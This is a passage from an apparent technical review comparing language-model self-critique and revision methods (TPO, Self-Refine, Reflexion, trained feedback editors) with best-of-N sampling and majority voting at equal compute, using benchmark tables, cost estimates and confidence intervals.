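| Arithmetic, if the policy rereads the prompt for every answer | 38 | 44 |

Best-of-30 uses about as many arithmetic operations as TPO, or up to a third fewer, while best-of-60 uses more in every case. The 57.5% result is the more informative of the two because best-of-60 used more computation than TPO and still lost to it more often than it won.

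TPO is much slower, however, because it has to generate its first batch of answers, two critiques, two sets of instructions and two batches of revisions one after another. At the lengths above, that is at least 2,400 tokens in sequence, compared with 400 for best-of-N.

Li and colleagues estimate that TPO uses about 9.3 quadrillion arithmetic operations (9.3 PFLOPs) per request. They compare this with the 72,840 PFLOPs needed to train the same policy on preference pairs, rather than with the compute used by best-of-N. Training happens once, while TPO uses this compute for every request, so TPO's total exceeds that of training after about 7,800 requests.

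The sample size also matters. Li and colleagues say they randomly selected 100 instances from the three datasets, which could mean 100 in total or 100 from each. The 95% intervals below assume one independent verdict per request.

| Comparison | TPO's win rate | Interval with 100 requests | Interval with 300 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against best-of-30 | 65.2% | 56–75% | 60–71% |
| Against best-of-60 | 57.5% | 48–67% | 52–63% |

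TPO's lead over best-of-60 would be just large enough to rule out chance with 300 requests, but not with 100. Neither confidence interval accounts for bias in the judge, and using more requests would not remove a bias towards longer answers.

### What the rejected answer contributes

Li and colleagues also ran a version without the rejected answer to test whether the comparison between two answers matters. The reward model still chose which answer to revise, but the policy listed only that answer's strengths and weaknesses.

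Both versions raised the average score of the sampled answers for a 70-billion-parameter model without preference training, and TPO raised it more from the second round on. For models that already had preference training, TPO still raised the scores, but the simpler version added little. This suggests that such models gain little from their own unaided critiques, and that a labelled pair gives them new information about what the reward model scores highly.

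The average covers every answer in a round, so selecting the highest-scoring one cannot explain the increase. But TPO is designed to raise this score, and the essay experiment showed that a rising score alone is weak evidence of better answers.

The first round brought the largest gain. More rounds could make up for fewer answers per round. Four rounds with five answers each scored about the same as two rounds with 15 each. The four-round setup used 25 answers instead of 45, or 33 calls instead of 49 including critiques and instructions, but it takes longer.

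A smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, got worse with each round. Li and colleagues attribute this to its weaker ability to follow instructions, since the model has to interpret a critique and act on it. TPO limits the damage by keeping every answer, unlike the basic form of Self-Refine, so the answer it returns never scores below the best of the first five.

### Feedback and editing models trained on human work

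TPO prompts one general-purpose model to answer, criticise and revise. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) instead trained separate models to criticise and revise. More than 7,000 people wrote feedback on answers from a range of language models, and other people edited some of those answers to follow the feedback. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the feedback and another on the edits. The first version of the editing model returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the feedback identified clear faults, so they trained it further with reinforcement learning.

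In the basic setup, a third model writes an answer and the feedback model writes ten critiques of it. A program discards any critique that calls the answer perfect and passes up to three of the rest to the editing model, which writes one revision. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests, this raised the score from 85.0 to 87.0, a difference within the margin of error. Larger versions did better:

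| Method | Does a reward model choose the final answer? | Arena Hard score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | No | 85.0 | 83.5–86.5 |
| Best-of-16 | Yes | 88.5 | 87.3–90.0 |
| One draft, 16 critiques, one edit | No | 89.0 | 87.5–90.3 |
| One draft, one set of critiques, 16 edits | Yes | 89.6 | 88.2–90.9 |
| 16 drafts, one edit of each | Yes | 90.2 | 88.6–91.4 |
| 8 drafts, 16 critiques and one edit of each | Yes | 91.0 | 90.0–92.2 |

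The strongest version beat best-of-16 by 2.5 points. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the difference is uncertain by about 1.7 points either way, so the lead on this benchmark is probably real.

Wang and colleagues estimate that this version generates about 16 times as many tokens as a single answer, which would make its token count similar to that of best-of-16. The estimate appears to leave out the critiques, since the eight drafts and eight edits alone make 16 answers. The feedback model wrote 64 critiques of each draft, or 512 in total, and the program ranked them by counting words such as "however", "improve" and "lack" to get 16 useful critiques per draft.

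The human feedback that the model learned to imitate averages 438 characters, and the answering model's replies on another benchmark, MT Bench, average about 2,200. If the lengths are similar here, the critiques alone contain as much text as about 100 answers, and the whole procedure generates about 120 times as much text as a single answer.

Going from best-of-2 to best-of-16 raised the score from 86.4 to 88.5, or about 0.7 points for each doubling of N. If that trend continued, best-of-120 would score about 90.5, half a point behind the feedback and editing system. The actual score might well be lower, since gains from selection often level off. Still, the system's 2.5-point lead over best-of-16 does not show that revision is better for the same amount of compute.

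The version with one draft, 16 critiques and one edit is closer to best-of-16 in the amount of text generated. It generated 64 critiques to get the 16 it used, so assuming the same lengths, it produced about as much text as 15 answers. It scored 89.0 without a reward model, while best-of-16 scored 88.5 with one. That difference is far too small to show which method is better, but it suggests that trained critique and editing can match selection with about the same amount of generated text.

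These systems are also faster than TPO because the feedback model can write its short critiques in parallel and there is only one round of editing. Wang and colleagues put the total wait at about twice that for a single answer.

The reward model had a large effect on the strongest system. When Wang and colleagues replaced it with a newer selection model, the score rose from 91.0 to 92.7, with an interval of 91.5 to 93.6. The newer model would probably improve best-of-16 too, so 92.7 is not comparable with the 88.5 that best-of-16 scored with the older model.

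They also tested the basic system with parts removed or replaced by the general-purpose model that wrote the answers:

| Setup | Arena Hard (95% interval) | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Average characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer without revision | 85.0 (83.5–86.5) | 57.6 | 2,200 |
| Trained feedback, trained editor | 87.0 (85.5–88.7) | 62.8 | 2,614 |
| Trained feedback, answering model edits | 85.4 (83.8–86.8) | 66.2 | 2,321 |
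| Answering model criticises and edits | 84.6 (83.1–85.8) | 64.6 | 3,587 |
| Trained editor without feedback | 84.5 (83.1–85.9) | 67.4 | 2,534 |

When the answering model criticised and edited its own work, its score on Arena Hard did not improve, although its answers became 63% longer. On AlpacaEval 2, every form of revision helped, and editing without any feedback helped most. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to difficulty. In their account, a general rewrite can improve answers to AlpacaEval 2's simple requests, such as how US states got their names, but for Arena Hard's technical questions a revision needs to address a specific fault. The explanation is plausible, but most of the Arena Hard intervals overlap, so the ranking of the setups there is uncertain.

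Wang and colleagues also ran a small test with people, comparing the scaled-up system with single answers from the same model. Of 44 usable comparisons, the revised answer was better in 16, worse in 7 and about the same in 21. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would occur about 9% of the time. The test did not include best-of-16, so people have not confirmed how revision compares with it, which is the main question here.

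### Earlier tests with summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues had earlier compared critique with best-of-N on summaries in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They fine-tuned OpenAI models to summarise one aspect of a text, criticise such summaries, judge whether a critique was helpful, and revise. For critique-based revision, the model wrote several critiques, picked the one it rated most helpful, revised the summary, and kept whichever version it rated less likely to contain a flaw.

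Saunders and colleagues compared critique-based revision with best-of-8, in which the model wrote eight new summaries and returned the one it considered least likely to be flawed. They describe the two methods' budgets as roughly equal. For large models, revision was competitive with best-of-8, but the results were too noisy to show which was better. For small models, revision had little or no effect.

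Critique-based revision looked weaker than a third method, in which the model revised the same summary eight times without a critique and returned the version it rated best. Revising with a critique beat a single direct revision only when the model selected the critique from several candidates, so much of the benefit came from selection. The model judged all the candidates itself, so the result may not apply to best-of-N with a good separate reward model.

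A different comparison favoured best-of-N. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) had people describe the most important shortcoming of each summary in a set of Reddit post summaries. A language model revised the summaries using this feedback, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on up to 5,000 of the revisions. People preferred the fine-tuned model's summaries to human-written ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 22.5% for summaries from the model that wrote the original drafts.

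Best-of-64 sampling from that original model, using a reward model trained on human comparisons, beat every fine-tuned model. However, it used 64 samples, while the fine-tuned models used one. The fine-tuned models also received feedback only through training, never as a critique of the summary being judged. The experiment is therefore a poor test of revision at inference time. The two approaches did work well together. In a separate evaluation, best-of-64 applied to the model trained on revisions won 50.8% of comparisons with human-written summaries.

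### Later variants without a best-of-N comparison

Four 2026 studies test related methods on open-ended tasks. All report gains over unrevised answers, but none includes best-of-N or gives the unrevised answers an equal budget.

The method closest to TPO is by Mo, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Self-Attention Network*. In each round, the policy analyses several of the highest-scoring answers, combines their strengths in a new one, criticises the result and writes several more. They reran TPO as a baseline. Their method uses 11.78 PFLOPs per request, about 27% more than TPO, so the two compute budgets are only roughly matched.

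On a newer version of Arena-Hard, the open model gpt-oss 20B scored 72.5 with single answers, 75.2 with TPO and 82.8 with the new method. With a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the new method did better on Arena-Hard and TPO did better on mathematics. The new method also raised the scores of the 8-billion-parameter model that had done worse with TPO. Mo and colleagues suggest that comparing concrete answers is easier for a weak model than acting on an abstract critique.

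With Alibaba's Qwen-3-Plus, the average reward on the HH-RLHF conversations fell from 2.47 to 1.96, which is hard to explain because the method returns the candidate with the highest reward-model score. If the same reward model chose and scored the answers, selection should have raised the average. The revised and unrevised answers may differ in some way unrelated to revision, which also casts some doubt on Qwen-3-Plus's gain on Arena-Hard, from 47.3 to 72.1.

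In *Writer-R1*, a study of longer writing, Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write scoring criteria for each request. Another model wrote a draft, received a review based on the criteria, and revised up to four times. The loop stopped once a draft earned 90% of the available points. If no draft did, the loop returned the highest-scoring one. On the WritingBench benchmark, this raised DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score from 0.796 to 0.864, compared with 0.838 when people supplied the criteria.

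The six writing models in that test averaged between 0.68 and 2.45 revisions per request, so the model that revised most wrote about three and a half drafts per request, and each draft was reviewed. The obvious control would be to draw four drafts independently and keep the one that scores highest on the same criteria. Without it, we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from revising and how much from having several attempts.

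In *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026), two models generated websites, and a third, Gemini 3.8 Flash, repaired them using critiques from several sources. A software agent then tried 100 tasks on the sites. Completed tasks rose from 81 to between 83 and 86 for one model's websites, and went from 94 to between 93 and 97 for the other's. The study did not include repair without a critique, so Gemini might have made some of the same improvements without one. The changes are also small for 100 tasks.

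Critiques based on reading the code listed about 15 problems per website, several times more than any other source of critiques, and led to the highest completion rates after repair. But when the researchers trained the original models on the repaired sites, people gave the lowest ratings to the models trained with code critiques, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

The best-controlled of these comparisons is between different critics. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a small set of human critiques to train a critic to cover the points that people consider important. Two other models, whose weights were left unchanged, then used its critiques to revise answers to mathematics, programming and Arena-Hard questions. Revisions improved more with these critiques than with critiques of similar length from critics trained by rival methods. This is good evidence that the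 content of a critique matters, but it does not show that a critique and a revision improve answers more than several extra samples would.

### Separating better answers from longer ones

Revision tends to lengthen answers, and many judges favour longer ones. AlpacaEval 2 reports two figures that help separate gains due to length from other gains. The raw win rate is how often the judge prefers an answer to a fixed reference answer. The length-controlled rate is an estimate of what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. The table combines results from Li and colleagues, who used two rounds of TPO, and Mo and colleagues, who used five rounds of TPO or of their own method.

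| Model and method | Raw win rate, before and after | Length-controlled win rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-SFT, TPO | 16.8 → 40.5 | 27.8 → 33.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, TPO | 34.9 → 48.5 | 36.9 → 39.1 |
| Mistral-Small (22 billion parameters), TPO | 38.5 → 60.5 | 45.7 → 53.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-SFT, compressed, TPO | 4.9 → 22.2 | 3.0 → 18.3 |
| gpt-oss 20B, TPO | 70.3 → 72.7 | 61.6 → 63.9 |
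| Qwen-3-Plus, Mo and colleagues' method | 68.4 → 71.7 | 65.1 → 57.6 |

In the first three rows, which are Li and colleagues' results, the length-controlled gain is only between a sixth and a third of the raw gain. With Qwen-3-Plus, controlling for length turns a gain of 3.3 points into a loss of 7.5. The other two rows barely change, so longer answers cannot explain every improvement. The adjustment may also be too harsh in places, since a revised answer can be longer because it covers something the first one missed.

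Selection also contributes to all of these gains, because both methods return the answer with the highest reward-model score, while the "before" figures come from single answers. Mathematics scores avoid the length bias but still include the effect of selection. Two rounds of TPO raised Llama-3.1-70B-SFT from 61.8% to 71.2% on 500 competition problems, but the reward model was used to select each answer from 15 solutions. The win rates against best-of-30 and best-of-60 separate revision from selection but are not adjusted for length, and no published TPO result corrects for both selection and length.

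Scheurer and colleagues come closest to separating rewriting, feedback and selection, and they used human judges. They compared revised summaries with the originals:

| Revision | Preferred to the original | Fixed the most important fault |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| With human feedback | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| With human feedback, best of five chosen by a language model | 69.1% | 57.4% |

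Asking for an improvement without giving feedback accounted for about half of the total gain over 50%, and feedback and selection each accounted for roughly a quarter. Length affected people's preferences even in these short summaries. People preferred the longest of five revisions to a randomly chosen one 65% of the time, but preferred the language model's choice to a random one only 56% of the time.

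Compared with a general request to improve, the feedback still raised the share of revisions that fixed the main fault by almost 19 percentage points, but it raised the share that people preferred to the original by only 4.5. A person had identified each fault, so these figures do not measure how well a model would revise using its own critique.

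## Equal-cost tests of self-critique

A program can check answers to mathematics, programming and factual questions, so researchers can count how many wrong answers a critique corrects and how many correct answers it spoils. In the cleanest tests, the model revises using only its own judgement, without an answer key. With older and smaller models, majority voting usually improved accuracy more than self-critique did on the same budget. With two newer reasoning models, self-critique changed so few finished answers that it barely raised or lowered accuracy.

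### Early tests with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Much of the early success of self-correction came from using the answer key. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that earlier studies had used the key to stop the loop as soon as the answer was right, so revision could fix wrong answers but never spoil right ones. They repeated the tests with and without the key on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and multiple-choice commonsense questions (CommonSenseQA).

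| Model and questions | One answer | With the key | One round, no key | Two rounds, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

GPT-4's fall from 95.5% to 89.0% is a net loss of 13 questions out of 200. GPT-3.5's collapse on the commonsense questions was probably due more to the prompt than to the model's reasoning. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options look plausible, so a request to look for problems makes the model more likely to switch. Wording also mattered for Llama-2, which scored 62.0% on GSM8K with one answer. A round of revision cut this to 43.5% with a prompt to look for serious problems, but only to 58.0% with a prompt to verify the answer and explain. None of the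 prompts Huang and colleagues tried raised accuracy.

They also found that the original Self-Refine experiments used an unfair prompt for one task, which was to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts. Only the critique prompt made clear that the text should include all of them. In the rerun, single answers covered 53.0% of the concepts and Self-Refine raised this to 61.1%. Putting the requirement in the first prompt raised single answers to 81.8%, and revising those answers lowered coverage to 75.1%. When a critique only restates a missing instruction, adding that instruction to the first prompt takes less compute.

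The same paper compared voting with debate, in which several copies of a model read each other's answers and update their own. Voting over three GPT-3.5 answers scored 82.5% on GSM8K. Debate scored 83.0% with nine answers in total, while voting over nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

Wang and colleagues ran a broader comparison, with up to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question and 100 questions from each of five datasets. They tested debate and also Reflexion, in which a model judges its own answer, writes a note on what may have gone wrong, and tries again. Voting beat both methods on four datasets and matched them on the fifth, HotpotQA, which contains multi-step factual questions. Reflexion did worst throughout. In debate, the answers became more alike with each round, so later rounds added little useful information to a vote.

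Their measurements of GPT-4 as a judge help explain why self-critique did so badly. GPT-4 judged each answer right or wrong, and it accepted most of the wrong ones. The last column below, calculated from their accuracy figures, shows the most that revision could gain if GPT-4 rewrote only the answers it rejected and got every rewrite right.

| Questions | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Largest possible gain (percentage points) |
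|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 15.6% | 0.8% | 1.0 |
| CommonSenseQA | 6.0% | 1.3% | 0.6 |
| HotpotQA | 2.9% | 0.6% | 1.0 |
| TheoremQA (university mathematics) | 23.2% | 5.5% | 13 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 46.1% | 8.9% | 21 |

On three of the five sets, even perfect rewriting could have added only about one point. The harder mathematics left more room for improvement, but the model could have improved only by solving problems it had just got wrong. When an answer key replaced the model's own judgment of its answers, Reflexion beat voting by a wide margin.

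Tree of Thoughts, in which a model proposes partial solutions, judges them and continues only the promising ones, has beaten voting at equal cost. Wang and colleagues tested it on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. It easily beat voting with GPT-4 but did considerably worse than voting with GPT-3.5. GPT-4's results were much worse when the partial solutions to keep were chosen at random, so its judgements were useful. It may be much easier to judge whether the remaining numbers can make 24 than whether a long derivation is sound.

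### Majority voting at each method's own cost

A test with 100 questions can't reliably detect a difference of a few percentage points, and Wang and colleagues gave no margins of error. Mirzaei therefore repeated the comparison with 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The models were three small Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each method faced a voting baseline that used as many tokens as the method itself:

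1. Draw 16 independent solutions to each question and record their lengths.
2. For various values of N up to 16, repeatedly pick N of the solutions at random and take the majority answer. The averages give a curve of accuracy against tokens.
3. Run the method under test and count every token it generates, including critiques and verdicts.
4. Find the accuracy of voting at that number of tokens, and compare the two on the same questions.

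When a method's cost fell between the costs of voting at two values of N, Mirzaei estimated voting's score by drawing a straight line between the two results. Voting's real curve lies above that line, so the estimate slightly favours the method under test.

The study made 36 comparisons, with seven methods on the two smaller models and four on the largest. After a correction for testing several methods at once, none was reliably better than voting and ten were reliably worse. In all ten, the model judged or rewrote its own output. Self-Refine, with three rounds of critique and revision, gave these results:

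| Model and questions | One answer | Self-Refine | Voting, same tokens | Self-Refine minus voting (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% | −6.3 (−11.5 to −1.2) |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% | −6.3 (−11.8 to −0.8) |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% | −4.7 (−8.5 to −1.3) |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% | −5.1 (−10.5 to +0.1) |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% | −3.6 (−6.9 to −0.9) |
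| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% | −6.3 (−11.1 to −2.0) |

In five of the six settings, Self-Refine generated about five or six times as many tokens as a single answer but had exactly the same accuracy, so it must have spoiled as many answers as it corrected. It therefore lost to voting mainly because the extra tokens didn't improve accuracy, and it made the answers worse in only one setting.

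Reflexion seemed to do better, but the smallest model (1.5B) marked its first answer correct on all 300 questions, so it never retried and the method amounted to a single attempt. Mirzaei also tested a version that always reflected and retried three times. It scored between 4.2 and 10.1 points below voting, with the largest gap for the 7B model on MATH-500.

The evidence is stronger for the overall pattern than for any single comparison. Only two of the ten losses remain statistically significant after correcting for all 36 comparisons. The three methods where the model assesses or rewrites its own work did worse than voting in all 18 of their comparisons, but those comparisons share questions and samples, and Mirzaei chose that grouping after seeing the results.

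A limit of 1,024 tokens per call also makes the MATH-500 results harder to interpret. It cut off some long solutions before they reached an answer, and the grader marked them wrong. This hurts methods that end in a single answer more than voting, which can still count its other solutions. For the 7B model, every method gave a readable answer to 109 of the 150 questions. On those, Self-Refine trailed by 4.5 points instead of 6.3, and the difference was no longer reliable. The 109 questions are probably easier than average, so neither figure is clearly right. GSM8K had no unreadable answers, so the losses of about four to six points there are more trustworthy evidence.

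### Counting against choosing on eight fixed samples

In the method Mirzaei calls "Best-of-N", the model picks one of its own eight solutions, without a reward model. Comparing its pick with the most common answer among the same eight solutions is a particularly clean test, because the two methods differ only in how they choose the final answer.

| Model and questions | Model chooses | Counting | Difference | Questions where the two disagree (of 150) |
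|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% | −8.0 | 30 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% | −11.3 | 55 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% | −5.3 | 17 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% | −17.3 | 48 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% | −2.0 | 8 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% | −1.3 | 24 |

Counting was reliably better than choosing for the two smaller models and roughly tied with it for the largest. The 1.5B model picked the first solution on the list about three-quarters of the time, regardless of what the solutions contained.

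The gap narrowed mainly because the larger model agreed with the majority more often. When either the model's choice or the majority's was right, but not both, Mirzaei found that the 7B model's choice was right 20% of the time on GSM8K and 33% on MATH-500. It would have to be right in more than half of these cases to beat majority voting. However, the reported gaps imply that these percentages come from one of five cases and two of six, far too few to predict what a larger model would do. On the 109 questions with readable answers, the 7B model's choice even beat voting by 2.7 points with equal compute.

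None of these experiments tests best-of-N with a reward model. The main experiment compares revision with voting, and the eight-sample test compares voting with a model choosing among its own answers without being trained to verify them. A reward model could do better or worse than voting. Mirzaei cites a study in which a model trained to verify its answers beat voting at about 7B parameters.

### Newer reasoning models

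Yang and colleagues tested more capable models with their SELF-POT benchmark in October 2026. It has 350 tasks: 60 in mathematics, 100 in programming, 160 workflows across simulated apps, and 30 jobs on a computer's command line. The five low-cost models were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen3-Next-80B, GLM-5, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax M2.5, all of which reason at length before answering. The researchers charged every call in dollars, including critiques and selections, and compared three methods with a single attempt:

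- The smaller parallel method could use up to twice the tokens allowed for one attempt. It drew two answers and kept one by majority vote in mathematics, or by the number of published examples passed in programming.
- The larger parallel method could use up to four times the allowance. It drew three answers, and the same model read them and picked one.
- Revision could also use up to four times the allowance. The model criticised its answer and rewrote it unless the critique passed it.

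An action in an app can't simply be discarded and sampled again, so on workflow and command-line tasks the parallel methods drafted two or four plans, and the model picked one to carry out. For revision, the model reviewed its own work after every two turns. The table gives the average change from a single attempt, in percentage points.

| Tasks | Smaller parallel method | Larger parallel method | Revision or self-review |
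|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.7 | +4.0 | +0.8 |
| Programming | +6.2 | −8.6 | −0.5 |
| App workflows | −4.2 | −4.6 | −7.2 |
| Command line | 0.0 | 0.0 | −5.0 |

The columns cover different models. The parallel averages include five models (three on command-line tasks), but revision ran only on Flash and Qwen3-Next because the others could not fit a full-length critique in their context windows. The tiny gain from two answers in mathematics is also not evidence about voting in general, since two answers that differ always tie and the first answer wins every tie.

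In mathematics and programming, revision had very little effect. Flash and Qwen3-Next began with 252 right answers and 68 wrong ones. Revision turned two wrong answers right and two right answers wrong. One of the corrected answers had originally run out of tokens, and one of the losses occurred when a critique ran out of tokens and the software discarded a correct program. Excluding these two cases, revision corrected one finished answer and spoiled one in 320 attempts. Unlike GPT-3.5, these models did not tend to change right answers to wrong ones, but they hardly ever found their own mistakes.

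On app workflows, by contrast, Flash completed 78 of 160 with a single attempt but only 55 with periodic self-review. With review, it completed 11 workflows that it had failed without review and failed 34 that it had completed. The loss remains statistically significant after correction for all 44 comparisons in the study, and the reviewed runs cost 1.5 times as much. Qwen3-Next completed none with or without review, so the average loss of 7.2 points across the two models comes entirely from Flash. The cause is unknown, and the terms of use for AppWorld, the benchmark that supplied the workflows, kept the researchers from inspecting individual runs. The runs with and without review were also separate, so review did not necessarily cause all 34 failures.

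Some of the parallel methods' losses on workflows came mostly from models failing to follow the format, rather than from poor plans. MiniMax failed to produce a usable plan or choice in 159 of 160 workflows, and GPT-OSS failed in at least 111. Flash, which could follow the format, completed 82 workflows with two plans and 81 with four, compared with 78 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

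### Why the same allowance did not mean the same cost

Revision and the larger parallel method had the same token limit but spent very different amounts. In mathematics and programming, revision cost between 1.2 and 1.9 times as much as one answer. Drawing three answers and choosing among them cost between 3.2 and 5.8 times as much. Flash's mathematics results show how this affects the comparison:

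| Flash on 60 mathematics tasks | Right answers | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 46 | 5.1 cents |
| Critique and revision | 48 | 9.6 cents |
| Three answers, majority vote | 50 | 14.4 cents |
| Three answers, model picks | 52 | 17.6 cents |

Every method gained between 0.4 and 0.5 correct tasks for each extra cent spent per task. The parallel methods scored higher, but they aren't clearly better value, and a difference of two tasks could be luck. All three methods were worse value than a single answer from a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, which got 57 tasks right at 10.3 cents per task.

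### A coding loss caused by failed selection calls

The larger parallel method lost in programming mostly because the software submitted nothing when the selection call failed to name a program. Across the five models and 100 tasks, at least one of the three programs was correct in 457 of 500 cases, a candidate coverage of 91%, but the method submitted only 376 correct programs. A single attempt was correct in 419 cases.

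Yang and colleagues applied other selection rules to the same saved programs:

| Rule | Right programs submitted | Conversion | Change from one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model picks, nothing submitted if the pick fails | 376 | 82% | −8.6 points |
| Model picks, first non-empty program submitted if the pick fails | 437 | 96% | +3.6 points |
| Program that passes the most published examples | 453 | 99% | +6.8 points |

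When selection failed, submitting an available program recovered 61 correct answers at no extra cost and turned the loss into a gain. GLM-5 was the most extreme case. It wrote a correct program for 88 tasks but submitted one for only 55 under the original rule. A reader who saw only the final accuracy would conclude that the extra programs did harm, but the loss occurred because the software had no fallback for failed selection.

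Choosing a program by running the published examples did better still and did not need a selection call. In the 98 cases where the three programs included both right and wrong ones, the examples led to a right submission 94 times, compared with 78 for the model's choice with the fallback. Running examples checks a program against facts about the task, so this result does not show that a model can judge its own work.

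In mathematics, where no examples were available, the models were about as good at picking a right answer as majority voting. Of 292 complete sets of three answers, 209 contained a right one. The models picked a right answer in 185 cases and majority voting in 182, a difference well within chance. Voting also cost between 12% and 21% less. This agrees with the near tie that Mirzaei found with weaker models at 7B, although a vote is less informative with three answers than with eight.

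### Larger models, longer reasoning and open-ended tasks

Neither 2026 study tested self-critique in a frontier model. Mirzaei tested models only up to 7 billion parameters because of hardware limits, and in SELF-POT the strongest model answered each question only once. A better model may recognise more of its mistakes, but it also makes fewer mistakes to repair. The published results do not show which effect is larger.

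Reasoning models complicate the comparison further because they can criticise and correct a solution before they finish the first answer. A separate critique then has only the mistakes they missed left to find. That may be why revision repaired so little in SELF-POT, but Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation or compare revision with letting the model reason for longer. They cite earlier studies in which reasoning beyond a certain length did worse than parallel sampling with the same budget, and a study of agents in which more reasoning effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent and benchmark.

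The results are least informative about emails, essays and advice. A mathematics answer is either right or wrong, so revising it risks making a right answer wrong, whereas a revision can improve one paragraph of an essay and leave the rest unchanged. Majority voting is also unavailable for these tasks, and Mirzaei accepts that self-critique may well beat the weaker alternatives that remain.

### Revision loops that get stuck

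More rounds of revision cannot help if the loop keeps returning to the same idea. In *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in three methods. They ran Self-Refine for 60 answers per question, along with a method that repeatedly summarises its work and answers again. The third method, recursive self-aggregation, keeps 12 answers at a time and writes each new one after reading three of the old ones. The questions came from mathematics olympiads, a harder mathematics set called AMO-Bench-P, and a collection of small games.

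A program grouped answers with similar reasoning and looked for groups that runs left less than 10% of the time after entering them. On average, 53.8% of runs entered such a group within their first four steps. For Self-Refine, the share ranged from 27% to 71%, depending on the model and the questions.

Getting stuck is harmless when the answer is right. To estimate how much accuracy is lost when it is wrong, Rance and colleagues compared pairs of runs on the same question that had both got stuck. In 15.4% of pairs, one run had settled in a group of answers that were all wrong and the other had not. They estimate from this that escaping such groups could raise accuracy by at least 5.8 percentage points.

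To address this, they pick one of three models at random for each call, hoping that the models do not all get stuck in the same place. The mixture contains GPT-OSS-120B and two much weaker models, Gemma 3 12B and Granite 4.1 8B. The table gives candidate coverage with 60 answers per question.

| Method | Olympiad questions | AMO-Bench-P | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent answers, GPT-OSS only | 82.8% | 64.5% | 79.0% |
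| Independent answers, mixture | 82.0% | 62.8% | 77.3% |
| Self-Refine, GPT-OSS only | 84.3% | 62.4% | 80.7% |
| Self-Refine, mixture | 86.3% | 65.0% | 77.3% |
| Recursive self-aggregation, GPT-OSS only | 80.0% | 66.7% | 79.0% |
| Recursive self-aggregation, mixture | 87.2% | 70.0% | 81.3% |

Averaged over all three sequential methods, the mixture's coverage was 3.3 points higher than that of independent answers from the same mixture. Its lead was only about 1.9 points over independent answers from GPT-OSS alone, which is the stronger baseline. Most of the lead comes from recursive self-aggregation. Self-Refine with the mixture gained 3.5 points on the olympiad questions and very little on AMO-Bench-P, and it lost 1.7 points on the games.

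The budget of 60 answers does not count the critiques, although Rance and colleagues report a similar pattern when they plot coverage against price. Rewording the question at each step or raising the temperature did not clearly help, so the benefit seems to depend on using other models.

Higher coverage did not guarantee a more accurate final answer, because random switching also led the loop away from right answers. GPT-OSS alone was better at keeping right answers, so Rance and colleagues started recursive self-aggregation with the mixture and gradually shifted to GPT-OSS alone. This raised final accuracy by 2.2 points on the olympiad questions and 2.3 on the games, compared with using GPT-OSS throughout. The baseline for these gains was the same sequential method with one model, not majority voting, and they did not report the same test for Self-Refine. The gains also relied on answers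 from other models, which self-critique does not have.

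## Tests where the critique brings outside information or comes from a trained critic

Revision should be most likely to beat best-of-N when the critique contains outside information, such as a test result, but the comparison is fair only if the best-of-N selector can use the same information. For example, a system that shows a model its failed tests could instead sample more programs and keep the one that does best on those tests, which is how the most accurate selection rule in SELF-POT chose programs.

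If the tests catch every wrong program and the system stops at the first pass, neither method can lose a right answer. In the accounting used earlier, $d$ is zero and conversion is 100%. Repair beats sampling only if a repaired program passes more often than a new program for the same task. The earlier example assumed success rates of 80% per attempt on the easy half of the tasks and 2% on the hard half. At those rates, a second independent attempt at a failed task succeeds only 15% of the time. To beat sampling, a repair must therefore succeed more than 15% of the time if it takes as much compute as one attempt, and more than 20% if it takes as much as two.

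### Repairing programs that fail tests

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, made this comparison with Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all of which are old models now. Their repair method worked as follows:

1. Draw several programs and run each on the full set of tests.
2. Stop if one passes.
3. Otherwise, show the model each failed program with its error message, and have it explain the fault and write a repair.
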